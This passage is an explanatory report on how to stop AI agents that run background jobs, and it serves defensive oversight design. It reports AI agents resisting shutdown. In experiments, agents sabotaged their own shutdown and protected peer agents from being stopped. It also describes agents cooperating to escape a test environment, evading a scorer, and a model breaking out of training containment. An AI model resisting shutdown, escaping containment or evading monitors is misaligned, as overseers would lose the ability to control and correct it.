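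*KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a report in the German trade publication etailment, describes AI agents that interfered with shutdown even though they had no work to finish. The researchers had told them only to examine their environment, so that an unfinished task could not explain any interference. The interference almost disappeared when the agents had a task unrelated to the shutdown, and rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

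This result is compatible with the maths experiment, where having a task seemed to cause the resistance, if resistance depends on whether the stop gets in the way of the task. Shutting down a model that is solving problems interrupts its work, while shutting down another agent doesn't affect the work of an agent that is busy with something else. An agent that is merely looking around may still respond to the other agent's shutdown because it is the most noticeable thing there. If so, the nightly library update (job D) would probably not lead an agent to interfere with its neighbours. A monitor whose job is to keep other agents running would be more worrying, because their shutdown looks like something it is supposed to prevent.

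According to etailment, presenting shutdown as routine also considerably reduced interference across the models. This is encouraging for operators who restart their systems every night, but less so for emergency stops, because they are rarely routine.

Perez argues that AI systems now resist being stopped outside the laboratory too. He cites a July 2026 incident in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test, found a way to communicate, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that agents can cooperate to escape their restrictions, but Perez does not describe them defying an order to shut down. In his account, they were breaking out of a test environment and evading the program that scored them, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

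### An experiment on work without an end

None of these experiments compares tasks that differ only in whether they have an end. Knecht and her colleagues come closest, because examining an environment has no obvious end, but the tasks they compared it with also differed in content. *ShutdownMod* leaves open-ended research tasks for future work.

Existing results are mixed on whether an indefinite job makes an agent harder to stop. The DeepMind control suggests that models accept a stop once their work is complete, which would make an indefinite job the hardest kind to stop. But an agent with an indefinite job can never claim to be nearly finished, which would remove one of the reasons newer models gave for carrying on, though agents that put the task first would still have a reason to continue.

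A direct test could use job C, the memory loop. Suppose an agent has merged 200 duplicate notes when a stop request arrives. Every run uses the same recorded history, and only the original job description changes. The job is to merge 205 notes, to merge 2,000, or to keep merging notes as they arrive. Any difference in how often the model stops would then come from how much work appears to remain.

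The possible explanations predict different results:

| If the model carries on because... | 5 notes left | 1,800 notes left | No end |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to reach completion | Most resistance | Less | Least |
| It values the work still to be done | Least resistance | More | Most |
| It does not know which instruction comes first | Similar | Similar | Similar |

Each version should also be run with an explicit rule that a stop request takes priority over the job. If ambiguity is the cause, the rule should remove most of the resistance in all three versions. If resistance remains mainly in the indefinite version, ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation.

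The indefinite job needs careful wording. "Keep merging notes until told to stop" makes the stop request part of the job, so an agent that obeys it has done everything asked of it. "Keep the notes free of duplicates" includes no stopping condition. Developers might treat the two instructions as equivalent, and it would be useful to know whether models do.

Besides whether the model stopped, the test should record how many notes it tries to merge after the request and whether any postponement has a time limit. The researchers should also vary whether the stop is permanent or only a restart, since the multi-agent results suggest this matters.

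Replaying recordings would measure only how models answer a request to stop. An agent might agree to stop when asked and still interfere with a shutdown it saw coming, so a second version of the test would have to run in an isolated environment where the agent could reach the stop mechanism, as in the maths experiment.

If a model failed to stop in 2% of runs with a finite job and 4% with an indefinite one, researchers would need about 1,100 independent runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent, so researchers would also need many different jobs. Some recordings should come from agents that have been running for weeks, because a model stopped after 200 notes may behave differently from one whose whole history is a job that nobody has ever interrupted.

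## How can an AI system with background work be built to stop reliably?

Recent models follow most genuine stop requests, but operators also need a way to stop the system when a model ignores the request or a command hangs. Designers can arrange the work so that little is lost when it stops, and they can put the stop control where neither the model nor its tools can interfere with it.

### Work that can stop at almost any moment

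An agent's harness can check for a stop order each time the model finishes a reply or a tool returns a result, and send nothing further to the model if it finds one. The check adds almost no overhead and does not depend on the model. But it happens only between steps, so a stop order given at the start of a 12-minute test run would not take effect until the run finished, and one given during a command that hangs would never take effect.

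Stopping between two steps is also not always safe. If an agent has renamed a function in one file but not yet in the files that use it, the program no longer works, even though every file is intact. The harness needs information about which steps must be completed together, and when the model plans the work as it goes, the model may be the only source of that information.

Saving progress limits the damage from a badly timed stop, because the job can resume from its last save. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a stop. Suppose a save takes *s* seconds and a forced stop comes every *M* seconds on average. A job that saves every *T* seconds spends about *s*/*T* of its time saving and about *T*/(2*M*) repeating lost work, since a stop comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when *T* = √(2*sM*). With a 2-second save and a forced stop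 every eight hours on average, the job should save about every 5.7 minutes, and it would spend about 1.2% of its running time on saving and repeated work.

A checkpoint saves only what the program controls. In CrewAI, one of the frameworks compared in *Airlock*, replaying from a checkpoint reruns every later task. If the agent sent an email after the checkpoint, the replay can send it again.

Programmers make steps repeatable, so that running a step again after a restart does no more than running it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is repeatable, but paying the customer $20 is repeatable only if the payment service can recognise the second request as a copy of the first. A language model may also choose a different step when the harness asks it again after a restart. The harness can avoid this by saving the model's decision before acting on it, then carrying out the saved decision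 after the restart instead of asking again.

Some outside services cannot recognise a repeated request. If the harness stops just after sending a text message through such a service, it cannot determine on restarting whether the message went out. The developer has to choose between possibly sending it twice and possibly not sending it.

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) describes programs that have one way to stop, which is to crash, and one way to start, which is to recover. Developers need recovery code anyway because machines lose power, and every ordinary stop of a crash-only program tests that code. Operators don't need to allow a grace period, because a forced stop is always acceptable. However, the program has to keep everything important outside its own process, in storage that survives the crash, and waiting for that storage slows it down.

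Automatic recovery can also undo a deliberate stop. If a supervisor program restarts every process that exits, a stopped agent may be running again within seconds. The stop therefore has to leave a lasting record that the recovery code checks before doing anything else, and only an authorised person should be able to clear that record.

### Permission that expires

These options all work only if someone sends a stop order and it arrives. A lease removes that requirement, because the job stops at a set time unless something outside it renews its permission. If the operator's connection fails, the job still stops when the lease expires.

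Work can continue for up to the full length of the lease after the last renewal, so a shorter lease stops work sooner but makes healthy work more likely to be interrupted. A job with a 60-second lease renewed every 25 seconds will survive one missed renewal but not two in a row. Who renews the lease matters even more. An agent that can renew its own lease can run indefinitely, and a script that renews it without checking anything is little better. A person who renews it every hour decides each time whether the work should continue, at least until renewing becomes a habit and they stop checking.

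A hung process cannot check whether its lease has expired, so something outside the process has to enforce the limit. Cloud services offer credentials that stop working after a set time. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends such credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

Requests for approval can expire too. *Stop Means Stop* describes a test in which an action waited for approval past its half-second limit. A watchdog program rejected the action, and a valid approval that arrived later did not release it. Without a rule like this, someone who finds an old request the morning after a shutdown could approve an action from a job that no longer exists.

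Some continuous duties must carry on while the agent is off. If an agent watches a company's servers for faults, the company may want a simpler standby to take over, such as a short program that alerts a person when a disk is 90% full. The standby needs no language model, but it will miss faults that take judgement to recognise, and the company has to maintain and test a second system that it rarely uses. The standby should have its own process and credentials so that it keeps running when the agent shuts down. The handover also needs a time limit, because a broken standby could otherwise keep the agent running. Job C, the memory loop, needs no standby because tidying notes can wait.

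### Reaching every sub-agent

An agent can pass a stop order to its sub-agents, which pass it to theirs. AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, does part of this in code with a cancellation token, an object that signals the stop to the parts of a run that share it. According to *Airlock*, the token cancels asynchronous tools and kills the programs that execute code, but synchronous tools run to completion and the agent finishes handling its current message. CrewAI offers no stop command, only limits on time and the number of steps.

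Delays can add up along the chain. If three levels of agents each take up to 120 seconds, and each starts its cleanup only after the level below has finished, stopping could take six minutes. Sending a shared deadline avoids this. The top-level agent might have to finish by 18:02:00, its sub-agents 20 seconds earlier, and their commands 20 seconds before that.

If the parent's model has to write the message that stops a sub-agent, stopping it also depends on the model sending that message. Models protected other agents from shutdown in the experiments on peers, which is a good reason to have the harness keep a register of every sub-agent and stop each one directly. The harness should close the register to new entries before it begins, because a sub-agent could otherwise start another one that the harness misses.

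A register of background tasks covers only the tasks started through it. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to start a second copy of itself as an ordinary program, which the register would not list. The system may also be unable to stop work it has handed to another company through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol.

### Why the final stop belongs outside the harness

Because a harness can have faults, and an agent may be able to edit it, the final stop has to rely on controls beyond the agent's reach. Three such controls cover different parts of the problem:

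- *Revoking credentials* cuts the agent off from outside services. Local work continues, and some services accept a credential until it expires because they do not check with whoever issued it.
- *A gate on outside actions*, such as Khan's SoundGate, leaves local computing running and covers only the tools connected to it.
- *Ending the process* through the operating system or the cloud host stops local computing. It cannot recall a request that has already left the machine or end work running elsewhere.

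Credentials give operators much more precise control if each job has its own. With one shared credential, an operator could not cut off the memory loop without also cutting off the database migration just before its commit. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, similarly recommends in IT Brew listing all the agents, giving each workload an identity and revoking its access when necessary. DigiCert has a commercial interest in managing identities, but the advice follows from the problem with shared credentials.

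Designers also have to decide what happens when the control fails. CrewAI lets a developer run a check before each tool call, which could serve as a gate, but *Airlock* notes that some errors in the check let the call go ahead. A gate that blocks every call when it fails is safer for stopping an agent, although one fault can then halt all of a company's legitimate work.

### Refusing late actions by number

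A request can be delayed in a queue or by a slow network and arrive after the operator has killed the process that sent it. Fencing handles this by giving each run of a job a higher number than the run before. Every action carries its run's number, and the gate rejects any action whose number is lower than the current run's.

Suppose job D's sub-agent asks the company's code store to replace a library, and the request gets stuck on the way:

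| Time | Event | Gate's current number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Run 41 starts | 41 |
| 10 s | Run 41 sends its request, which the network delays | 41 |
| 12 s | The operator cancels run 41, and the gate's number rises | 42 |
| 15 s | A replacement, run 42, installs a newer version of the library | 42 |
| 20 s | The request from run 41 arrives, and the gate refuses it because 41 is less than 42 | 42 |

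Without the number, the old request would overwrite the newer version at 20 seconds, eight seconds after the operator had cancelled it.

The gate's number has to rise when the operator cancels the run. If it rose only when run 42 sent its first action, the old request could still get through between seconds 12 and 15. If the operator wanted no replacement run, the number would never rise, and the old request could get through at any time after the cancellation.

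SoundGate reaches the same result by keeping a record of cancelled runs. According to *Stop Means Stop*, cancelling a run also drops any actions the gate is holding for it. Fencing requires storing only the current number for each job, however many runs the operator has cancelled.

The agent must not be able to choose its own fencing number, or run 41 could label its request 43. Fencing cannot stop a request that passed the gate at 11 seconds and was delayed afterwards, so the check should be as close as possible to the point where the action takes effect. A database that checks the number as part of its own commit leaves no gap between the check and the action.

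### What each option costs

The table compares the options when a developer uses each of them alone.

| Option | Worst-case delay | Work lost | Reliance on the model's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking at safe points | The longest step; endless if a step hangs | Little or none | None if the harness checks; full if the model has to notice a message |
| Saving progress | None, because the operator can kill the job at any time | Everything since the last save | None if the harness does the saving |
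| Repeatable steps | None, for the same reason | The interrupted step | Some, if the model has to label its steps |
| Crash-only software | None | Anything not yet in storage | None |
| Lease | The length of the lease | Everything since the last save | None if renewal and enforcement are outside the agent |
| Standby system | The time limit on the handover | Faults that only the agent would have noticed | None if the switch is outside the agent |
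| Stop order passed on by agents | The delays at every level added together | Depends on each sub-agent's cleanup | Full, if models pass on the order |
| Stop order sent from a register | The shared deadline | Depends on each sub-agent's cleanup | None for registered sub-agents |
| Fencing | None for actions that have not passed the gate | The refused actions | None |
| Forced stop from outside | Seconds, or longer if services keep accepting old credentials | Everything unsaved | None |

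Saved progress and repeatable steps make a stop less disruptive, but they do not stop the system. A forced stop works whatever state the jobs are in, but it can be disruptive if nobody has prepared them for it.

### A two-minute stop for the four jobs

A designer can combine these options for the agent with four background jobs. Suppose a controller, a small program outside the harness, keeps a time limit for each job and can end all four, and the operator presses stop.

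| Time after the order | What the controller does | What is still running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Refuses all new work; disables job D's schedule, then tells its sub-agent to stop; aborts job A, the test run; tells job C, the memory loop, to halt at its next safe point | B, C and perhaps D's sub-agent |
| By 30 s | Confirms that C has halted and revokes its credentials | B and perhaps D's sub-agent |
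| 90 s | Confirms that B, the database migration, has committed | Nothing, if D's sub-agent has stopped |
| 120 s | Kills whatever remains, revokes every remaining credential and raises the gate's numbers | Nothing on the company's machines |

The operator waits at most two minutes. If nothing is running after 90 seconds, the controller can carry out the last step then. The company loses the completed part of the test run and anything D's sub-agent had not saved. It loses nothing from the memory loop, because that loop stops between two pieces of work.

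No job can change this timetable. C gets 30 seconds no matter how many notes it still has to merge, and B has a 30-second margin.

Two minutes may still be too long if the agent is doing serious harm, so the operator should be able to skip to the last step, even though this will wreck the migration.

### If the migration hangs

Suppose B has not committed after 90 seconds. The controller cannot detect whether B is slow or stuck, so it waits until the 120-second deadline and kills it. Say the migration had been running for 40 minutes and an engineer needs an hour to clean up the partial change. Repeating the migration takes another 40 minutes, so enforcing the deadline adds 100 minutes of work.

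The operator should be able to change the deadline when giving the stop order, because no single deadline suits both routine restarts and emergencies. Waiting another three minutes would save those 100 minutes if B committed in that time. In a routine restart, a minute of waiting is about as bad as a lost minute of work, so the wait is worthwhile if the chance of a late commit is above 3%. In an emergency, each extra minute of running might do damage that takes 40 minutes of work to repair. Three more minutes would then add 120 minutes of repairs, so the wait would not be worthwhile even if the migration were certain to commit.

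The kill can also leave it unclear whether the migration was committed. B might have sent its commit at 119 seconds and been killed before the database replied. The migration can include an identifying entry in the same commit, so that the entry is saved only if the whole change is. After the restart, the recovery code checks for the entry and repeats the migration only if the entry is missing.

A commit request could also arrive at 125 seconds, after the engineer has started cleaning up. If the database checks run numbers, it will reject the request. Otherwise, the old migration could become permanent while the engineer is undoing it.

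### OpenAI's automated shutdown controls

OpenAI is developing one of the few outside stops whose workings a large AI company has described publicly. It told two members of the US Congress in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The letter answered questions about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

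Casar (2026), one of the two recipients, dates the letter to 31 August in his published reply, but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) cites his office for a date of 2 September. Casar called the response insufficient, mainly because OpenAI had not released its logs. He also complained that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. An automatic stop would need to handle such disconnections, because a disconnected monitor cannot trigger it.

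OpenAI's publications from August describe a process that still depended on people. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small unit of text) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. A case that used both periods in full would take an hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches.

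This process sensibly calls for a pause when there is doubt. OpenAI said in its technical report on the July incident that it was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when staff do not respond to an alert. The company was developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task type as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as an "end goal", so the letter to Congress referred to controls that were still being built.

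A second incident, on 20 September, showed that quick detection is not enough. A model in training used a gap in network filtering to reach the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed. If these times all start from the breach, the agent ran for more than two hours after the review began.

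OpenAI announced a more direct control on 9 November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the steps:

1. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
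3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. Once someone has stopped the job, Control Room refuses its later requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the engine does not have to check permission for every request. Each stored permission remains valid for a short time and then expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

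According to Raj, OpenAI put the stop in the inference engine because research jobs run on many pieces of code that change often, which makes that code a poor place for a critical safeguard. The engines have fewer, more uniform routes, and every request must pass through one of them.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitoring model can also trigger Control Room to stop a frontier training job without human involvement. If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject all requests until it recovers. The Insider reports that this rule first covered research on frontier models and was due to extend to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

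Control Room stops the model, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's program may keep running after it loses access to model output. If the agent with four jobs used such a system, the test run and the migration would continue, because neither needs a model to finish. The memory loop would stop merging notes if it relied on the model to choose which ones, though it might stop partway through a change. The nightly update could still start if its schedule requested a new ID. An operator would need a separate control to end the processes and disable the schedule.

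CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped a job and how many of those stops were false alarms. The 35-second limit is therefore OpenAI's own figure, and it starts only when the system receives the order to stop. In the September incident, most of the delay came after a person had begun reviewing the alert. The public accounts do not establish how much of that time was spent deciding to stop the agent and how much was spent trying to stop it.

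## Should a job that never ends be allowed to hold up a shutdown?

A controller outside the harness can end every background job within two minutes, but its designer still has to decide which jobs should get any of that time. Indefinite jobs make this difficult, because waiting for one to finish means never stopping. The four main options are to let no job delay a stop, to let jobs delay it up to a fixed limit, to let a few critical jobs block it until a named person overrides them, and to leave the decision to the AI system.

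### The case for each position

People who want no delay can point out that whoever orders a shutdown may have information the system lacks, and may have no time to explain. Early railways worked on this principle. Perez describes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, under which staff warned drivers of an obstruction by clipping small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

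The objection is that an abrupt stop can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. In a chemical plant, the running process controls heat and pressure, and stopping it abruptly can release toxic gas. US workplace law therefore allows the shutdown to proceed "in a safe and orderly manner" when a court halts a dangerous operation.

A fixed limit gives jobs time to reach a safe point and gives the operator a known maximum delay. The US aviation regulator followed similar reasoning when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two fatal crashes. The order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing". An airline's service runs indefinitely, but each flight ends, and the regulator waited only for the flights in progress. However, someone has to choose a limit before knowing the circumstances, so it may be too short for a slow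 migration or too long for a serious fault.

Letting critical jobs block a shutdown leaves the decision to someone who understands the damage it would cause. US law similarly assigns the emergency shutdown of hazardous plants to "qualified operators". After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit to order one.

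But a block keeps the system running whenever the named person is absent, slow or wrong. In 2014, a gas release at a DuPont plant killed four workers. The control room had received several alarms, but the operators blamed the high pressure on a familiar problem with water in the pipes. Pilots abort only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches that the rules require them to abort. A block is safer if it lapses unless the named person confirms it. OpenAI's process for its most serious alerts similarly defaults to a pause.

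The argument for letting the AI system decide whether a shutdown should wait is that it may be the only component with information about which steps belong together, and it is available at any hour. Aviation provides a precedent, since certified flight-control software can take control from the pilots, but such software also contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes. The operator may be pressing stop because the AI system's judgement has failed, in which case its judgement about the stop is unreliable too. Perez adds that an AI system can corrupt the evidence used to make the decision. A designer can still use the AI system's information by having it report how much time it needs and letting a separate controller decide whether to grant that time.

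### What a minute of waiting costs

A simple model makes these positions easier to compare. Suppose a stop request reflects a real fault with probability *p*. A real fault costs *h* for every minute the system keeps running, and stopping a job abruptly costs *L*. Waiting *w* minutes then costs *p* × *h* × *w* on average. If the job finishes in that time, the wait saves *L*, so it is worthwhile only when

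*w* < *L* / (*p* × *h*)

If one request in ten reflects a real fault, a fault costs $1,000 per minute and an abrupt stop costs $5,000, each minute of waiting costs $100 on average. The longest worthwhile wait is 50 minutes. The limit depends heavily on why the operator pressed stop:

| Reason for the stop | Chance of a real fault | Longest wait worth making to save $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly restart | 0.1% | 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days |
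| No reason given | 10% | 50 minutes |
| Alarm that is right half the time | 50% | 10 minutes |
| Confirmed fault | 100% | 5 minutes |

Even with a confirmed fault, it is worth waiting 90 seconds for the database migration (job B) to commit. But waiting for the memory loop (job C) to finish is not worthwhile in any row of the table, because the loop never ends. An operator who waits an hour and then kills it risks another hour of harm and still suffers the loss. As long as *p* and *h* are above zero, waiting is therefore worse than killing the loop immediately, however large *L* is.

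Waiting for the loop's next safe point takes at most 30 seconds, which costs $50 on average when the operator gives no reason for the shutdown. If an interrupted merge would cost $100 to repair, the wait is worthwhile.

The next table applies the four positions to these two jobs, using the $5,000 and $100 losses. It assumes that a fault does damage until both jobs have stopped.

| Rule | Average cost of a stop with no reason given | Cost if the fault is real |
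|---|---|---|
| No delay | $5,100 | $5,100 |
| Up to two minutes, with each job stopping as soon as it safely can | $150 | $1,500 |
| The loop blocks the stop, and the named person answers after eight hours | $48,000 | $480,000 |
| The AI system chooses the same waits as a careful operator | $150 | $1,500 |
| The AI system decides to finish the loop | No upper limit | No upper limit |

The fixed limit does well here because the migration commits on time. If the migration hangs, the operator waits the full two minutes and loses it anyway, at an average cost of about $5,200. That is only slightly worse than stopping at once, and the limit saves far more than that difference when the migration commits.

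Waiting is better with these figures because the faults are fairly mild. If a real fault cost $1 million per minute and the operator gave no reason for the stop, it would be worth waiting at most three seconds to save $5,000. An operator who suspects that kind of fault needs an immediate stop. The model also leaves out the inconvenience of a late restart, so it doesn't justify postponing a nightly restart for three days.

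### When other people depend on the job

Stopping an indefinite job can cost more the longer it runs. Suppose other companies come to rely on a monitoring service, and each day adds $200 to the cost of stopping it abruptly. Over a year, that cost rises from $5,000 to $78,000, and the formula's limit rises from 50 minutes to 13 hours.

Delaying a shutdown helps only if stopping the service will cost less after the wait, so age and popularity alone don't justify a 13-hour delay. If 20 minutes' notice lets customers switch to something else and cuts the loss from $78,000 to $30,000, it saves $48,000 at an average cost of $2,000. Once the customers have switched, there is no reason to keep waiting. The length of the delay should depend on how much loss each extra minute prevents, and someone other than the service's owner should check that estimate, since the owner profits from keeping it running.

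Anthropic had to carry out a shutdown of this kind in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, it had 90 minutes to take down Fable. Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

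A stop can also cause harm that continues after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A court had blocked the first order because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government issued a second one with the same effect.

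### When the job is a safety monitor

A safety monitor is the hardest case for the model, because the cost of stopping it keeps growing while it is off. Suppose an operator suspects a fault in a monitor, and keeping it on costs $100 per minute on average, as before. Without it, undetected problems elsewhere would cost $150 per minute. Keeping the monitor on is then cheaper every minute, which seems to justify delaying the shutdown forever.

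This conclusion holds only if nothing else changes. A standby that catches two-thirds of the problems would reduce the $150 to $50, and stopping the monitor would then be cheaper. If the systems the monitor watches can also stop, the operator can stop them first and the monitor last, as Kubernetes does with its sidecars. The monitor may therefore need time for a handover, but the operator can limit that time.

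A railway disaster shows what can happen without a handover. In July 2013, a crew member parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Too few hand brakes were on to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Running the engine was in effect an indefinite job that kept the train safe. Regulators responded with rules for securing parked trains that addressed the dependence on a running engine.

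A monitor should not be exempt from shutdown, because it may be the part that has gone wrong. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers designed to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered the malware only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### When the stop order is a mistake or an attack

Making a stop control easy to use also makes it easy to misuse. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. But making the control harder to find can be dangerous. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

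On modern British trains, the effect of a passenger alarm depends on where the train is. If a passenger pulls the alarm at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the train keeps moving while the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. This works only if passengers can tell that someone has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm and saw little response, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An AI system that needs 90 seconds to reach a safe point in a migration should similarly show the operator that it has accepted the shutdown order and how long remains. Otherwise, the operator may cut the power just before the migration commits.

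Waiting is a poor defence against a malicious shutdown order, because it does just as much damage after a delay. Checking who sent the order is quicker and more useful. Designers should also limit what the order authorises, so that an impostor who shuts an agent down cannot also make it delete its files or hand over its privileges.

### Rules from AI developers

OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposed that users should always be able to start a graceful shutdown. It also acknowledged that stopping an agent could sometimes do more harm than good, for example if a faulty agent were helping in a medical emergency, and recommended preparing fallback procedures.

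OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes closer to a rule on indefinite jobs. It requires a "shutdown timer" in every scope of autonomy, the limits within which a model may act without asking. It also requires sub-agents to stop work when asked and the model to prepare for an abrupt shutdown. A timer gives even the memory loop an end date, but how much this helps depends on who can renew the timer. The loop also needs a separate, much shorter limit on how long it may continue after someone presses stop.

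The *Model Spec* also ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules first, then the application developer's, then the user's. At the same level, a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one, so a developer who started an indefinite job can end it with a new message. But a developer's standing instruction to keep monitoring outranks a user's request to stop, unless a higher rule gives the stop priority. Developers who want users to be able to stop a job should say so explicitly.

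Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should default to inaction if two of the highest-level rules conflict. That suits the memory loop, which can safely do nothing, but not a migration that is halfway through a change. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to pause or stop it, though Claude may object. This rules out letting the model overrule a legitimate stop, but the harness can still wait 90 seconds for a migration to finish.

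### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing how a stop should happen, because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to halt high-risk systems in a safe state. The Act's introductory text adds that these systems should have "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", which counts against leaving the decision to the system. Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

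The Act sets no time limit for reaching a safe state, so a company could comply by stopping the system at once, if that is safe, or by allowing a few minutes for cleanup. Waiting for a job that never ends would be hard to defend, because the system would never stop.

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. Three of these, the EU's AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. None of the 40 specifies what a safe halt requires or the order of its steps. In their main safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to delaying or withholding development or deployment, but none of the frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running.

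South Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. The recipient must comply unless it has "good cause" not to. That exception could protect people who would be hurt by an abrupt stop, but a company might also use it to argue that its service is too important to interrupt.

Public authorities in the EU cannot operate the stop control that Article 14 requires, although they can order systems off the market. The commentator Alex Goryachev notes that since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office can also request measures that restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

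### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often stops happen in practice. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and set aside 80 to develop his coding questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then classified the other 1,400 independently, and he resolved their disagreements under a procedure he had fixed before applying it to the whole set. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

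| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| A government order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, someone could have. This is a reason to be wary of any rule that keeps a system running until a named person acts. The evidence is only indirect, though, because these cases include unused legal powers as well as unused switches, and Perez did not measure how long anyone waited.

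In the other 632 incidents, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. But among incidents involving AI systems that act with little supervision, 30 of 35 lacked the technology. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the figures provide little evidence about coding agents.

The study probably overstates how rarely people stop harmful systems in general, because a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported. The coding also involved difficult judgements. The two models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed the coding of five. He also treated harms from deepfakes and similar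 content as legal gaps, which increased the number of cases with missing authority.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two members of the US Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* to give the government authority to stop a running AI system. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

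*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill covering systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to slow the system or shut it down. Tom's Hardware reports that serious incidents include unintended conduct that kills ten or more people, and sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction. A model that disabled its own stop mechanism could therefore trigger government action even if nobody was hurt.

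The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might therefore not cover the breach of Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test with an unreleased model, even though the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

The possible orders resemble the choice between a pause, a graceful shutdown and a forced stop. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* describes this range as a way to match the response to the incident's severity. But Perez points out that the bill does not specify the sequence in which to apply its measures, and that none of them covers the servers that run an agent's program. An order to stop a model's output would therefore leave the same gap as OpenAI's Control Room. Fines for defying an emergency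 order reach $20 million a day, which gives companies a strong reason to comply but does not settle whether they may take two minutes or two hours to shut down safely.

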